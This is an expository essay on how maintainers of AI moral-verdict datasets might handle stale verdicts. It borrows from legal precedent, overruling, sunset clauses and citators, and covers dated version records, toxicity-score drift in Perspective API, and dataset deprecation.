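Each case in the model consists of factors, and each factor favours one of the two sides. An earlier case governs a later one if the later case is at least as strong for the side that won. Let *s* be the earlier case and *s*′ the later one. Let *pro* be a case's factors for the outcome of *s*, and *con* its factors against that outcome. Then *s* governs *s*′ if

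*pro*(*s*) ⊆ *pro*(*s*′) and *con*(*s*′) ⊆ *con*(*s*)

where ⊆ means "is contained in". In words, the later case has every factor that supported the old outcome and no new factor against it. If it fails either condition, a judge can distinguish the earlier case.

The model then adds time, so that a case counts as a precedent only for later cases. Two cases decided on the same day or in the same week can count as simultaneous, because neither court could have read the other's reasons.

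The third ingredient is a hierarchy of courts, which Di Florio and colleagues base on the civil courts of England and Wales. Higher courts bind lower ones, never the reverse, and some courts also bind themselves. A marker on a case shows that the court could overrule its own earlier decisions when it decided that case, as the UK Supreme Court can when it sits in a larger panel.

A later case overrules an earlier one if three conditions hold:

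- The earlier case is a precedent for the later one.
- The later case has the opposite outcome.
- The court that decided the later case ranks above the court that decided the earlier one, or is the same court with the power to overrule itself.

Once a case is overruled, it no longer binds anyone. Until then, a lower court can't disregard it, even if that court expects a higher court to overrule it.

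When a court goes against a binding precedent without the power to do so, lawyers say that it decided the case *per incuriam*, meaning in ignorance of a binding decision. The model has no record of what the judges knew, so it infers ignorance from the contradiction. Identifying such a decision can require following a chain of cases, because a court may depart from an earlier decision of its own that was itself *per incuriam*. A lower court, however, must follow even a mistaken decision from a higher court.

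To decide a new case, the model collects the binding precedents and removes any that a court has overruled, along with the deciding court's own *per incuriam* decisions. Of the rest, it follows the most recent decision of the highest court. Di Florio and colleagues prove that this always gives a single answer if at least one binding precedent remains and no two of the highest court's decisions are simultaneous.

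Another of their results is that if two cases with opposite outcomes both govern some new case, each must also meet the conditions for governing the other. A program could therefore detect any clash between two verdicts when the later one is added to the collection, and warn the maintainer before the clash affects an answer.

### A phone at a restaurant table

Suppose a repository has rating panels and a review board whose verdicts bind the panels. The verdicts in this example are invented, and real opinion may have moved the other way.

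| Case | Decided by | Factors for "rude" | Factors for "acceptable" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent glance | Board, 2020 | Companion is speaking | Under a minute; sound off | Rude |
| Buzzing text | Board, 2026, with power to overrule itself | Companion is speaking; user types a reply | Under a minute | Acceptable |
| Silent text | Panel, later | Companion is speaking; user types a reply | Under a minute; sound off | To be decided |
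| Long scroll | Panel, later | Companion is speaking | Sound off | To be decided |

Until 2026, the board's verdict on the silent glance settled all the other cases. If it was rude to look at a silent phone for a few seconds, it was at least as rude to type a reply with the sound on or to scroll for ten minutes. Accepting the buzzing text contradicted that verdict, so the board used its power to overrule the earlier verdict.

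The panel must now call the silent text acceptable, because the buzzing text was acceptable and turning the sound off can only make a text more acceptable.

If the board had left both verdicts in force, the silent text would have had to be both rude and acceptable. A system that looks up the most similar case couldn't choose between the verdicts on the facts, because the silent text shares three of its four factors with each. Its answer would probably depend on wording, so two people at the same table could describe the same act and get opposite answers. Used as training labels, the two verdicts would pull the model in opposite directions.

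A rule that the newest verdict wins would also settle the silent text, but it would treat the long scroll differently from the formal model. The buzzing text doesn't govern the long scroll, because someone who scrolls for ten minutes can't be excused for being quick. The silent glance would therefore still govern under the newest-wins rule, and the long scroll would stay rude. Under the formal model, the long scroll has no verdict, because the silent glance no longer governs any case.

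The formal model seems right here, even though most people might still find the long scroll rude. The old verdict on it followed from the claim that even a glance was rude, and that claim no longer holds. Overruling one verdict can therefore leave cases that the new verdict doesn't cover without any verdict. Before overruling, a maintainer should list the cases that only the old verdict governs and collect new verdicts on them.

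Suppose an ordinary panel, unaware of the 2020 verdict, had accepted the buzzing text. The panel had no power to overrule the board, so its verdict would be *per incuriam*. The silent glance verdict would remain in force, and the silent text would be rude. Crowd workers nearly always judge this way, since they don't usually see earlier verdicts on similar cases. When their answers contradict an old verdict, a maintainer should treat them as evidence that the verdict may be stale, and leave the overruling to whoever has the authority.

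### When the overruling was itself a mistake

In the 2024 model, a decision can overrule a precedent even if the court had no right to make that decision. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) corrects this. Such a decision, called *per incuriam*, now overrules nothing, and the case it seemed to overrule counts again. A court also makes no error by going against a precedent that another decision had already validly overruled.

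Suppose the repository had a council above the board, and the council had ruled in 2024 that the buzzing text was rude. The board's contrary verdict of 2026 would then be *per incuriam* (made in disregard of binding authority). Under the 2024 model, that verdict would still have overruled the silent glance, leaving the long scroll without a verdict. Under the 2025 rules, the silent glance counts as a precedent again, so the long scroll is rude. If a maintainer had deleted the silent glance in 2026, it could not be reinstated.

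The newer paper expresses these rules in a modal logic, a formal language with operators for ideas such as "in every relevant case" and "from now on". Every case has a unique name, so a formula can represent which decision overruled which. Di Florio and colleagues prove that their basic axioms are sound and complete, meaning that they yield all and only the statements that hold in every model of this kind. In principle, a program could use the logic to check whether a classifier's answer follows from the precedents. The newer version is cruder in one respect, because a court can either always overrule itself or never do so, whereas the 2024 version allowed this to vary by case.

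Both papers are theoretical, and a moral repository would need substantial additions before it could use either model. Social Chemistry 101 has no dates for its verdicts and no hierarchy of deciding bodies. Its situations are sentences, so someone would have to turn them into factors, perhaps with a language model's help. The models also assume that a factor always favours the same side, but a change in norms may reverse which side it favours. If everyone else at the table has a phone out, one generation of raters might see that as an excuse, while the next might think the whole table is being rude. The model would treat that factor as favouring the same side in 2020 and 2026, and could apply an old verdict to a case in which the factor now counts against it.

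## Expiry dates and scheduled review

A court can overrule a precedent only when someone brings a case that challenges it, and a maintainer usually rechecks a stored verdict only when something looks wrong. Legislatures avoid this problem by writing a sunset into a law, a date on which it lapses unless they renew it. American experience with sunsets suggests that a deadline is good at forcing a decision but doesn't guarantee that anyone will look at new evidence first.

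### Precedents that lapse on a set date

In *Sunsetting Judicial Opinions*, Katyal (2004) proposed that the US Supreme Court announce in advance that some of its national security decisions would stop being binding. At the time, the Court was about to decide whether prisoners at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention in federal court. Katyal, a law professor who represented military defence lawyers in the case, complained that both sides were arguing about what the Court had meant in 1950, when it refused a similar request from convicted enemy prisoners after the Second World War. Even the detainees' lawyers treated that decision as correct and argued only that it didn't cover people whom no tribunal had convicted.

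Under the proposal, the Court could have a decision expire after a set number of years, such as five, or after an event, such as the end of a war. Until then the decision would bind everyone as usual. Afterwards no court would have to follow it, though judges could still cite its reasoning if they found it persuasive, as federal appeals courts do now with decisions from other regions' appeals courts.

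One of Katyal's reasons is that judges make mistakes, especially in an emergency, when they have little time and information and tend to overreact, and precedent makes those mistakes last. The other is that few people challenge a Supreme Court precedent, because trial and appeals judges have to follow it and a challenger must expect to lose in both courts. The reasoning therefore goes untested for decades. With an announced date, everyone would know when the question will reopen and have time to collect evidence.

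Katyal considers the objection that precedent is supposed to limit the power of any one group of judges, and temporary decisions might free them to experiment. Katyal replies that permanent precedent gives judges more power, since five of them can bind people who haven't been born. A more worrying version of the objection is that judges may give the government whatever it asks for because the decision is only temporary. Senator Feingold made a similar point about the temporary parts of the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law that Congress passed soon after the attacks of September 2001. He suggested that if a measure was so bad that Congress would adopt it for only two years, perhaps Congress shouldn't adopt it at all. Katyal calls the problem serious but answers mainly that courts already side with the government most of the time, which is a weak reason for making it easier for them to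 do so.

The other two objections are that people can't plan around a decision that will lapse, and that a later reversal would be unfair to those who lost under the old rule. Katyal responds to the first that the Court sometimes overrules itself anyway, so an expiry date at least gives people notice. He responds to the second that any change in the law raises the question of how to treat people who lost before it. He also limits the proposal to national security, partly because settled law may be worth more in other fields.

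The most relevant worry for a collection of moral verdicts seems to be that people take less care over temporary decisions. A team that knows its verdicts will expire in three years may be tempted to settle for one annotator per case.

### What happens at the deadline

A law with a sunset clause expires if nobody acts, instead of staying in force. Katyal's best example is the law on independent counsels, prosecutors who investigated senior officials and answered to almost no one. Repealing it would have required members of Congress to vote against ethics in government, which few wanted to do. But the law ran for only five years at a time, and after long investigations of two presidents' administrations, its supporters couldn't persuade Congress to renew it. According to figures Katyal cites, states that used sunsets to review public agencies closed one in five of those they reviewed, changed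 one in three, and kept fewer than half with little or no change.

Deadlines work less well when renewal becomes routine. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required certain states and counties to get federal approval before they changed their voting rules. A formula selected places that used devices such as literacy tests and had low turnout in the 1964 election. Congress intended the requirement to last five years but kept renewing it. In 1975 it extended the formula using data from 1972, and in 1982 and 2006 it added 25 years each time without changing the formula. By 2004, the gap between white and Black voter registration in Alabama had fallen to 0.9 percentage points, from 49.9 in 1965.

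In *Shelby County v. Holder*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2013) struck down the Voting Rights Act's coverage formula by five votes to four (Center for the Study of Federalism, *Shelby County, Alabama v. Holder*). Congress had compiled a large new record before renewing the Act in 2006. According to the Court's official summary, the majority objected that Congress had re-enacted a formula based on 40-year-old facts instead of using this record to write a new one.

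Old data don't prove that a rule is no longer needed. The appeals court had found the evidence from 2006 sufficient, and even the majority credited the Act with much of the improvement. Still, the case shows why renewal should include a new review. A maintainer who put a new date on 10,000 old verdicts without asking anyone would make the collection worse, because users would trust the date.

It also helps to say what a date means. In *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court allowed universities to consider race in admissions. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for the majority that the Court expected such preferences to be unnecessary in 25 years. Katyal suggested reading this statement as a judicial sunset, but admitted that it was a hazy one. The statement could equally be a forecast, and it includes no way to check whether the preferences are still necessary.

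The group Students for Fair Admissions sued Harvard and the University of North Carolina 11 years into the 25-year period and, as SCOTUSblog reports, asked the justices to overrule *Grutter*. In 2023, five years before the expected date, the Court ruled against both universities. Chief Justice John Roberts stressed that *Grutter* had set a time limit, according to Carolina Journal's *US Supreme Court rejects use of race in admissions*. The Harvard Crimson reports that Justice Brett Kavanaugh also treated the 25 years as a real limit, and understood the dissenting justices to mean that the preferences could continue indefinitely. So the justices never agreed on whether there was a deadline, and the date served mainly as an argument for one side. An expiry date on a stored verdict should come with a statement of what lapses and what evidence would renew the verdict.

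### Laws that lapse without a date

Most old laws have no expiry date, but some legal systems recognise desuetude, the principle that a law can lapse through long disuse. In Scotland, a pre-1707 act of the Scottish Parliament can lapse this way, but only if people have also long followed a contrary practice. Most American courts reject the principle. West Virginia's accept it only when people have openly broken a law for years and officials have conspicuously declined to enforce it, and they don't apply it to acts that are wrong in themselves.

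In *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes* (1982), Guido Calabresi, then a law professor at Yale, suggested that courts might treat an outdated statute much as they treat their own precedents. Statutes often outlive the majorities that passed them, because blocking a repeal is much easier than passing one. If a statute no longer fitted the surrounding law and probably no longer had majority support, a court could revise it, set it aside or threaten to do so, which would push the legislature to reconsider. The legislature could then pass the statute again if it still wanted it.

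One objection to letting unelected judges update old statutes is that they would have to guess what a legislature would now vote for. A dataset maintainer can ask people instead, since polling 50 of them about one verdict costs only a couple of pounds in wages. Desuetude, the doctrine that a law can lapse through long disuse, is harder to apply to a dataset, because disuse of a stored verdict means only that users haven't asked about the subject. Widespread contrary behaviour is better evidence that a verdict is out of date, though people also break norms they still believe in.

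### How quickly precedents lose force

Landes and Posner (1976), in *Legal Precedent*, treated precedents as a kind of capital, like machinery, that loses value as conditions change. A ruling about collisions between horse-drawn wagons, for example, is less useful once people drive cars. They recorded the age of the cases cited in 658 federal appeals decisions from 1974 and 1975. They compared the number of citations to cases from each past year with the number of opinions courts wrote that year, since recent cases would otherwise look more valuable just because there are more of them.

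If precedents lose value at a constant yearly rate *δ*, the value left after *t* years from an original stock *I* is

*P* = *I* e<sup>−*δt*</sup>

Most of Landes and Posner's estimates of *δ* were between 2 and 7% a year. The rate for Supreme Court precedents as a whole was 3.8%, which halves their value in about 18 years. Civil rights precedents from other courts lost value at about 33% a year, which halves it in two years, but that estimate is based on only 43 decisions from a period when this area of law was growing very quickly.

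Landes and Posner expected general precedents to last longer than specific ones, so a broad principle of liability should outlive a ruling that railroads must post flagmen at certain crossings. Supreme Court precedents, which they took to be more general, lost value more slowly than those of other courts in 13 of 16 comparisons. Among stored verdicts, rules about a particular device or app might likewise age faster than rules about paying attention to one's companions.

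Later research casts doubt on the constant rate. Black and Spriggs (2013), in *The Citation and Depreciation of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent*, followed decisions issued between the 1946 and 2004 terms, 6,299 of them according to a review by Lee Epstein on Jotwell. The Supreme Court's citations to a precedent fell by 65% over its first ten years, or about 10% a year. Once a precedent was 40 years old, citations fell by only 11% over the next ten years, or about 1% a year.

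The overall rate of aging can fall even if each precedent ages at its own constant rate, because those that age fast drop out early and leave the durable ones behind. But it is hard to tell in advance which precedents will last. Black and Spriggs found that most of the features lawyers had suggested made little difference. Epstein notes, for instance, that constitutional and statutory decisions lost citations at nearly the same rate. Anyone who sorts moral verdicts by how fast they will age should therefore expect some errors and check for them.

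A drop in citations also doesn't show that a precedent is wrong. Landes and Posner describe a "superprecedent", a decision so clear and effective that it prevents disputes from reaching court, so judges might never need to cite it. A precedent can also go unused and then become useful again, as some did during the controversies over impeachment and executive privilege in the 1970s. Frequent citation isn't a sign of approval either. *Measuring Precedent in a Judicial Hierarchy* points out that some citations are incidental and others negative. Lawyers and judges constantly cited the 1950 decision on enemy prisoners during the Guantánamo litigation, yet it was one of the precedents Katyal most wanted to lapse.

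The number of times a system retrieves a verdict from a case repository is equivalent to a citation count. Maintainers can use this number to help decide which verdicts to check first, because a stale verdict does more harm if the system uses it every day, but they can't use the number to tell whether a verdict is stale.

### From a rate to a review date

The same equation can help to set a review schedule if *r* is the yearly rate at which verdicts of some kind go stale. Suppose all of them are right at the start. After *t* years, the stale share is

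1 − e<sup>−*rt*</sup>

and the time until a share *s* has gone stale is −ln(1 − *s*)/*r*. The rates below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for everyday moral verdicts.

| Yearly rate | Stale after 5 years | Stale after 10 years | Time until 5% are stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 51 years |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 10 years |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 5 years |
| 3% | 13.9% | 25.9% | 1.7 years |

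Using the legal rates here would be a mistake. At 4% a year, a third of the verdicts would be stale within a decade, yet most everyday norms have changed little in 20 years. The lower rates in the table seem more plausible for most verdicts, and the highest rate seems plausible only for a few subjects.

Social Chemistry 101 is about seven years old and contains 292,000 rules. Roughly 10,000 of them would be stale at a rate of 0.5% a year, and about 55,000 at 3%. The formula may overstate the long-run total because it leaves out reversals, in which a stale verdict becomes right again. Using one average rate for a mixed collection may also overstate it. If half the verdicts went stale at 0.5% a year and half at 3%, 27% would be stale after 20 years, but the average rate of 1.75% would predict 30%.

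A maintainer can estimate *r* from a repeat survey. If 5% of verdicts have changed after seven years, after allowing for noise, the rate is −ln(0.95)/7, or about 0.7% a year. But the review date is very sensitive to errors in that 5%. If the true figure is between 1 and 9%, the time until 5% of the refreshed verdicts are stale could be anywhere from 4 to 36 years. With an estimate this uncertain, the maintainer should plan for the early end of the range and lengthen the interval if the next review finds few changes.

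### Expiry, fading weights and evidence

A hypothetical repository holds 1,000 verdicts about behaviour at funerals, which go stale at 0.1% a year, and 1,000 about messaging etiquette, which go stale at 3% a year. The maintainer could give every verdict a fixed expiry date, give verdicts less weight as they age, or wait for evidence of change.

A single five-year term suits neither group. When it ends, about five of the funeral verdicts are stale, so the maintainer re-polls 200 for each one that needs changing. About 139 of the messaging verdicts are stale by then, and an average of 7% are wrong over the five years. Separate terms work better. To keep the stale share under 5%, the maintainer would need to re-poll the messaging verdicts about every 20 months, but could leave the funeral verdicts for decades if sure of how quickly they go stale.

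Re-polling every item in a large collection is also too expensive. At the pay and answering speed assumed in the earlier £1,900 estimate, asking 50 raters about each rule in Social Chemistry 101 once would cost nearly £700,000 in wages.

Weights that shrink with age avoid a sudden cut-off, but they cannot change a verdict without new votes, and even then they may change it slowly. Suppose 40 of 50 people called some way of messaging rude, and each vote loses half its weight every five years. After five years the tally is 20 to 5, which is still 80% for "rude". Now suppose 20 new people answer, and 15 of them find it acceptable. The combined tally is 25 to 20, so the verdict is still "rude" even though three-quarters of the new raters disagree. If votes lost half their weight every two and a half years, the tally would be 15 to 17.5 and the verdict would change to "acceptable". That faster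 rate would not suit the funeral verdicts, because it would reduce 50 votes that are still valid to the equivalent of 12.5 in five years and let a few unusual new raters change the result.

Age weights can do more damage when a system uses them to choose which verdict to retrieve. Suppose a user asks about wearing headphones at a funeral. The repository has a five-year-old verdict on that question, with a similarity score of 0.9, and a new verdict that headphones are acceptable on a train, with a score of 0.6. If the age weight halves the older verdict's score to 0.45, the system follows the verdict about the train.

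For norms that hardly change, it costs little to review verdicts when there is evidence they may be stale, such as a run of complaints, a change in the law or the result of a small random check. If 5% of a group's verdicts are stale, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Checking each verdict in the sample with 50 raters would cost about £140 in wages. Finding one stale verdict would justify drawing a larger sample before re-polling the whole group, since a sample of 59 would include at least one 45% of the time even if only 1% of the group's verdicts were stale.

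Waiting for complaints alone would fail because, as Katyal says of courts, people rarely challenge what they take to be settled. Users who defer to an AI system have even less cause to object, so messaging norms could change a good deal before anyone reported a problem. A scheduled random check doesn't depend on someone noticing, so it seems the best way to review most of a collection. A maintainer could check the funeral verdicts every ten years and the messaging verdicts every year, check sooner if evidence of change appears, and fully re-poll only the groups that fail. Close verdicts would need more than 50 raters.

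### When a verdict lapses with no successor

After *Shelby County*, the requirement to get federal approval remained, but the formula that determined where it applied was gone and nothing had replaced it. Texas announced a photo identification law for voters within 24 hours, according to the National Constitution Center's *Shelby County v. Holder*.

A repository that deletes expired verdicts would create the same kind of gap. The system would still have to answer the user, so it would use the next most similar verdict, which may be about a different situation, or rely on the model's training, which may be just as old. If the maintainer sets the expiry date at the point where 5% of a group have gone stale, 95% of the deleted verdicts would still be right. Even at a rate of 3% a year, an unchecked verdict takes 23 years to become more likely stale than not. Deletion makes sense only if the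 fallback is better than a verdict with a 95% chance of being correct, which it usually won't be.

Katyal's version of lapse is more suitable. An expired verdict would no longer settle the question but could still count as one piece of evidence until new answers arrive. This also protects a collection whose creators have moved on and will never renew its verdicts.

Some verdicts should be removed at once, even if there is no replacement yet. If a state passes a new privacy law, for example, following the old reply in Feng and colleagues' game company case could expose a user there to a lawsuit. Until experts review the case, the system would do better to say that the law has changed and recommend a lawyer.

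If a new survey is late, a short extension can also cover the gap. *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* argues that regular deadlines are valuable because security powers tend to expand and become entrenched. It cites the renewal of Section 702, which lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad. Congress couldn't agree on new terms before the power was due to lapse at the end of 2023, so it added a few months through a defence bill and then renewed the power for two years in April 2024. A dataset maintainer could likewise extend a group of verdicts for six months. Only one extension should be allowed, because a maintainer who can keep postponing the survey has no real deadline.

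## Version histories and warning flags

When a maintainer overrules a verdict or lets it lapse, the change needs to reach the people and systems that use it. The text of an old court decision doesn't show whether a later court has overruled it. A lawyer who opens an old volume to the 1985 ruling on what doctors must tell their patients will see no warning that the UK Supreme Court overruled it in 2015. Lawyers therefore use separate services that track how later courts treated each case.

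### How lawyers check a case

A citator lists the later decisions that cite a case and labels how each one treated it. Frank Shepard, a publishing salesman, started the first American citator in the 1870s, according to LexisNexis, which now owns Shepard's. Westlaw introduced a rival, KeyCite, in the 1990s, and Bloomberg Law sells a third, BCite. These services also trace a case through its earlier and later proceedings and list articles that discuss it, as Jenkins Law Library's *Using Case Verification Citators* explains.

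Legal editors read new decisions and label the citations, and a citation service puts a coloured flag beside each affected case. On KeyCite, a red flag means the case is no longer good law on at least one point. The flag applies to the whole case even if a later court rejected only part of it, so a careful lawyer reads the later decision too.

The flags are not very reliable. *Is it a “Good” Case?* (Niedringhaus, 2019) reviews Paul Hellyer's study of 357 citations that at least one of three services, Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite, had labelled as negative. Shepard's and KeyCite missed or mislabelled about a third of them, and BCite more than two-thirds. All three agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 citations, or 15% (also reported in beSpacific's *Is it a “Good” Case?*). The services probably perform worse than these figures suggest, because the sample leaves out any negative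 citation that all three missed.

Hellyer also found that one wrong label can lead to errors in the labels on other cases. A flag on a moral verdict should therefore link to the survey or decision behind it, so that users can check it.

Statutes need a different tool, because legislatures amend them piece by piece. A point-in-time edition shows a statute as it stood on a chosen date. The British government's legislation website offers this for many Acts, and warns readers when its editors haven't yet added an amendment. A court that tries someone in 2026 for something they did in 2019 will normally want the 2019 text. Occasionally a legislature backdates an amendment, for example by passing it in 2021 with effect from 2019. The correct answer to a question about the law in 2019 then depends on whether someone asks before or after the amendment was passed.

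### A dated record for a moral verdict

The record for each stored verdict could include the exact wording of the case, the share of raters who chose each answer, the population they came from, and the date the maintainer asked them. It could also include the period for which the verdict holds, the date it entered the repository, its status, and any verdict that replaced it.

The period shows when the public held a view, and the entry date shows when the repository added it. A backdated amendment similarly has one date for when it takes effect and another for when it was passed. Database designers call a record with both kinds of date *bitemporal*.

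In a hypothetical case, a maintainer asks 300 American adults in 2020, and a comparable group in 2026, about phoning a friend without texting first. The maintainer later finds another team's 2023 survey that used the same wording and a similar sample.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Acceptable | Rude | Rude |
| Answers | 70% acceptable, 30% rude | 35% acceptable, 65% rude | 42% acceptable, 58% rude in 2023; 35% and 65% in 2026 |
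| Population | American adults | American adults | American adults |
| Date asked | March 2020 | March 2026 | March 2023 and March 2026 |
| Holds | From March 2020 until some time before March 2023 | From March 2026 or earlier | From March 2023 or earlier |
| Date entered | June 2020 | May 2026 | October 2026 |
| Status | Superseded, opinion changed | Superseded, start date corrected | Current |
| Replaced by | Version 2 | Version 3 | None |

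The first revision records a change of opinion. The second leaves the verdict as it was and moves its start date back by three years, which also narrows the period in which version 1 could have stopped being true. Both revisions affect what the repository should return:

| Date of the phone call | Query made in January 2026 | Query made in July 2026 | Query made in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
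| March 2020 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| June 2022 | Acceptable | Unclear | Unclear |
| June 2024 | Acceptable | Unclear | Rude |
| Day of the query | Acceptable | Rude | Rude |

Someone asking in December 2026 whether a call in June 2024 annoyed a friend needs the answer in the last column. A researcher reproducing a test score from January 2026 needs the first column, including its mistakes, because those verdicts were the answer key at the time. A query therefore needs two dates, either of which can default to today.

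Where the table shows "unclear", the system should return both verdicts with their survey dates, rather than a crossing date estimated by drawing a straight line between surveys. The estimated date at which the line crosses 50% depends on which surveys are used. The 2020 and 2026 surveys alone would put it in August 2023, and adding the 2023 survey would move it to about April 2022.

If the maintainer had instead found that the raters in 2020 saw the wrong case, version 1 would get the status "wrong from the start". The maintainer should then exclude it from the results for any question about manners but keep it in the file, because the researcher reproducing an old score would need it.

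Maintainers could add a rough version of this record to existing collections with little work. For example, the seven months in which workers annotated Social Chemistry 101 are known, so a maintainer could enter those dates for every rule at once. The maintainer would have to mark nearly every rule as "not checked since".

### A silent change in toxicity scores

Perspective API is a well-documented example of what can happen without such a record. Since 2017, this free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has scored comments from 0 to 1 for toxicity, meaning rudeness likely to drive people away.

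In 2020, Gehman and colleagues used Perspective to build RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into a prompt and a continuation. To test a language model, researchers have it continue the prompts and then score its continuations with Perspective. Any text that scores above 0.5 counts as toxic.

Perspective had scored the original sentences before September 2020. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored them with Perspective in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. The average toxicity of the prompts fell by 34%, from 0.29 to 0.19, and that of the continuations fell from 0.38 to 0.28. The number of toxic prompts dropped from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, while only 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

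This distorted published comparisons because researchers who test a new method often copy older methods' scores from earlier papers. Suppose two models write equally toxic text, but one was scored in 2020 and the other in 2023. If scores for their text fell as much as those for the prompts, the model scored in 2023 would look about a third less toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of UDDIA, a method for reducing toxicity, a few months after a conference had accepted the paper on it. Its worst-case toxicity score fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. The older methods' scores also fell, and UDDIA performed worse relative to them than it had in the published comparison.

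Rescoring also changed the rankings in HELM, a public benchmark run at Stanford that had tested 37 models with these prompts over about six months. The share of toxic output changed for 13 models and the rank changed for 24, so at least 11 changed rank only because other models' scores changed. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place, although its share of toxic output fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. The top-ranked models hardly moved.

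Rescoring a model's continuations but keeping the old labels on the prompts caused a further problem. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and under the old labels the "toxic" group includes thousands of prompts that the current service rates as non-toxic. These probably lead to milder continuations, which would explain why models looked less toxic this way than when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything. A maintainer who updates the verdicts in a test but not its categories could make the same mistake.

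Jigsaw had retrained the model behind the service, so the fall in scores doesn't show that the public had become more tolerant of rude comments. There were good reasons to retrain it. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) notes that slurs and coded language change, and that early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Some of the fall may therefore have come from correcting old errors. But Jigsaw published no list of changes and gave users no way to keep using an earlier version. It announced some updates in an online group, but said there that it couldn't announce them all. Outsiders therefore can't tell corrections from changes in standards, a distinction that the status field in the phone call record is meant to capture.

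Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish every score with its date and the text that was scored. They also suggest that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed control set of texts and rescore it whenever a new model is added. If the control scores have changed, the maintainers should rescore all the earlier models too. The same approach would work for a system that gives moral verdicts. A maintainer could give it the same 200 cases every month, and any change in its answers would reveal an unannounced update.

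As of early December 2026, Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as Perspective's last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. After that date, nobody will be able to rescore old text or check a published score against the service. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these to study how the service behaved, but not to find out how it would have scored other text.

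### Planning for change before release

Dataset creators can do some of this work in advance. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) lists questions for anyone who collects labels from crowd workers. One is whether the creators have reason to think the annotations may change over time, and whether they plan to update the dataset. Another is which changes in conditions or definitions would affect the dataset's usefulness, since some labels depend on a law or a medical standard.

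The researchers answer their own questions for an imaginary collection of 20,000 tweets rated for toxicity. They say that perceptions of the tweets will certainly change, so they record the month and year of each tweet and of its ratings. They also publish the instructions and the rest of the process, invite other teams to collect new ratings in the same way, and promise to append the results. Anyone who downloads the data has to leave contact details.

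These answers would fix the most obvious gap in Social Chemistry 101, its missing dates, and the contact details would give a maintainer a way to warn users. But users would still need to know what to do with old ratings once new ones are appended. If a tweet has one set of ratings from 2022 and another from 2026, one user might use the later set, another might average the two and a third might never notice the second set. Giving each set a status would make clear how to treat it.

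Sometimes a whole dataset has to go. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues proposed a procedure for this in 2022, in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, where to deprecate a dataset means to declare that people should stop using it. As *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) summarises it, the creators should publish:

- their reasons
- a plan for removing the data and limiting any harm that the removal causes
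- a way for users to appeal
- a timeline
- rules for later access, usually only for research, legal or historical purposes

Under the framework, publishers should also have authors confirm that they haven't used a deprecated version. The framework's rules for later access may be the most valuable part for moral verdicts, because historians of public opinion will want the superseded ones.

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) adds an option short of full withdrawal, in which maintainers replace a test's faulty parts and keep the rest. This suits a moral test with only a few stale answers better than withdrawing it. The paper also proposes public lists of withdrawn tests, which other organisations could maintain when the creators have moved on.

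Warnings about a dataset often fail to reach the people who use it. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reports that datasets commonly stay in use after their creators have deprecated them, even in peer-reviewed papers. It suggests that hosting sites assign a new version number whenever a file changes, and that they keep the deprecation report on a permanent page linked to the dataset's identifier so that anyone who follows an old reference finds the warning.

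### Where warnings get lost

A permanent page helps only those who go back to the original source, and many users of moral verdicts never do. Suppose the maintainers of Social Chemistry 101 flagged the rule that it's rude to refuse a meal someone made for you. To pass the flag on, the maintainers of the Commonsense Norm Bank would need to know which of their reworded entries came from that rule. Someone else may have merged the bank into a larger collection by then, and each copy makes the link harder to trace.

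The simplest remedy is for every copy, even one reworded by a program, to keep the original row's identifier and version number. A script could then check the copies against the source before each new use and list any that are flagged there. Lawyers do something similar when they run the cases in a brief through a citator before filing it. Adding identifiers later is much harder because it means matching copies to their originals by wording.

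Training breaks the link entirely, because none of a model's parameters belongs to a single example, so a flag has nothing to attach to. Filtering can leave even less of a trace. In the survey by Hartmann and colleagues, 29 papers used Perspective to remove toxic text before training a model. If Perspective wrongly scored a harmless sentence as toxic, the filter removed it from the training data, and correcting the score later wouldn't put it back. Some projects also used Perspective to grade the finished models, so the grades were unlikely to reveal its errors.

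A system that retrieves verdicts from a repository can act on a flag immediately only if it reads the live record. Developers often store a copy to make searches faster, and a new flag on the original doesn't affect the system until they refresh the copy.

If the system passes an old verdict to the language model with a warning flag attached, the model may still rely on that verdict. It would be safer for ordinary software to replace the old verdict with the current one before the model sees it, except when the user asks about the past. Even after this replacement, the model may have learned the old verdict in training and lean towards it.

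Retraining is slow and expensive, so developers will rarely do it for a single verdict. In the meantime they can add the new verdict to the model's standing instructions, which is practical for a few dozen corrections but not for thousands. They can also record which version of each dataset went into each model. When a maintainer withdraws a stale verdict, developers would then know which models to test for it, although the record wouldn't remove the verdict from those models.

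### How AI developers record changes to their own rules

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. These documents contain rules and principles chosen by a company rather than verdicts from the public, but they also change, so users need to know which version applied at a given time.

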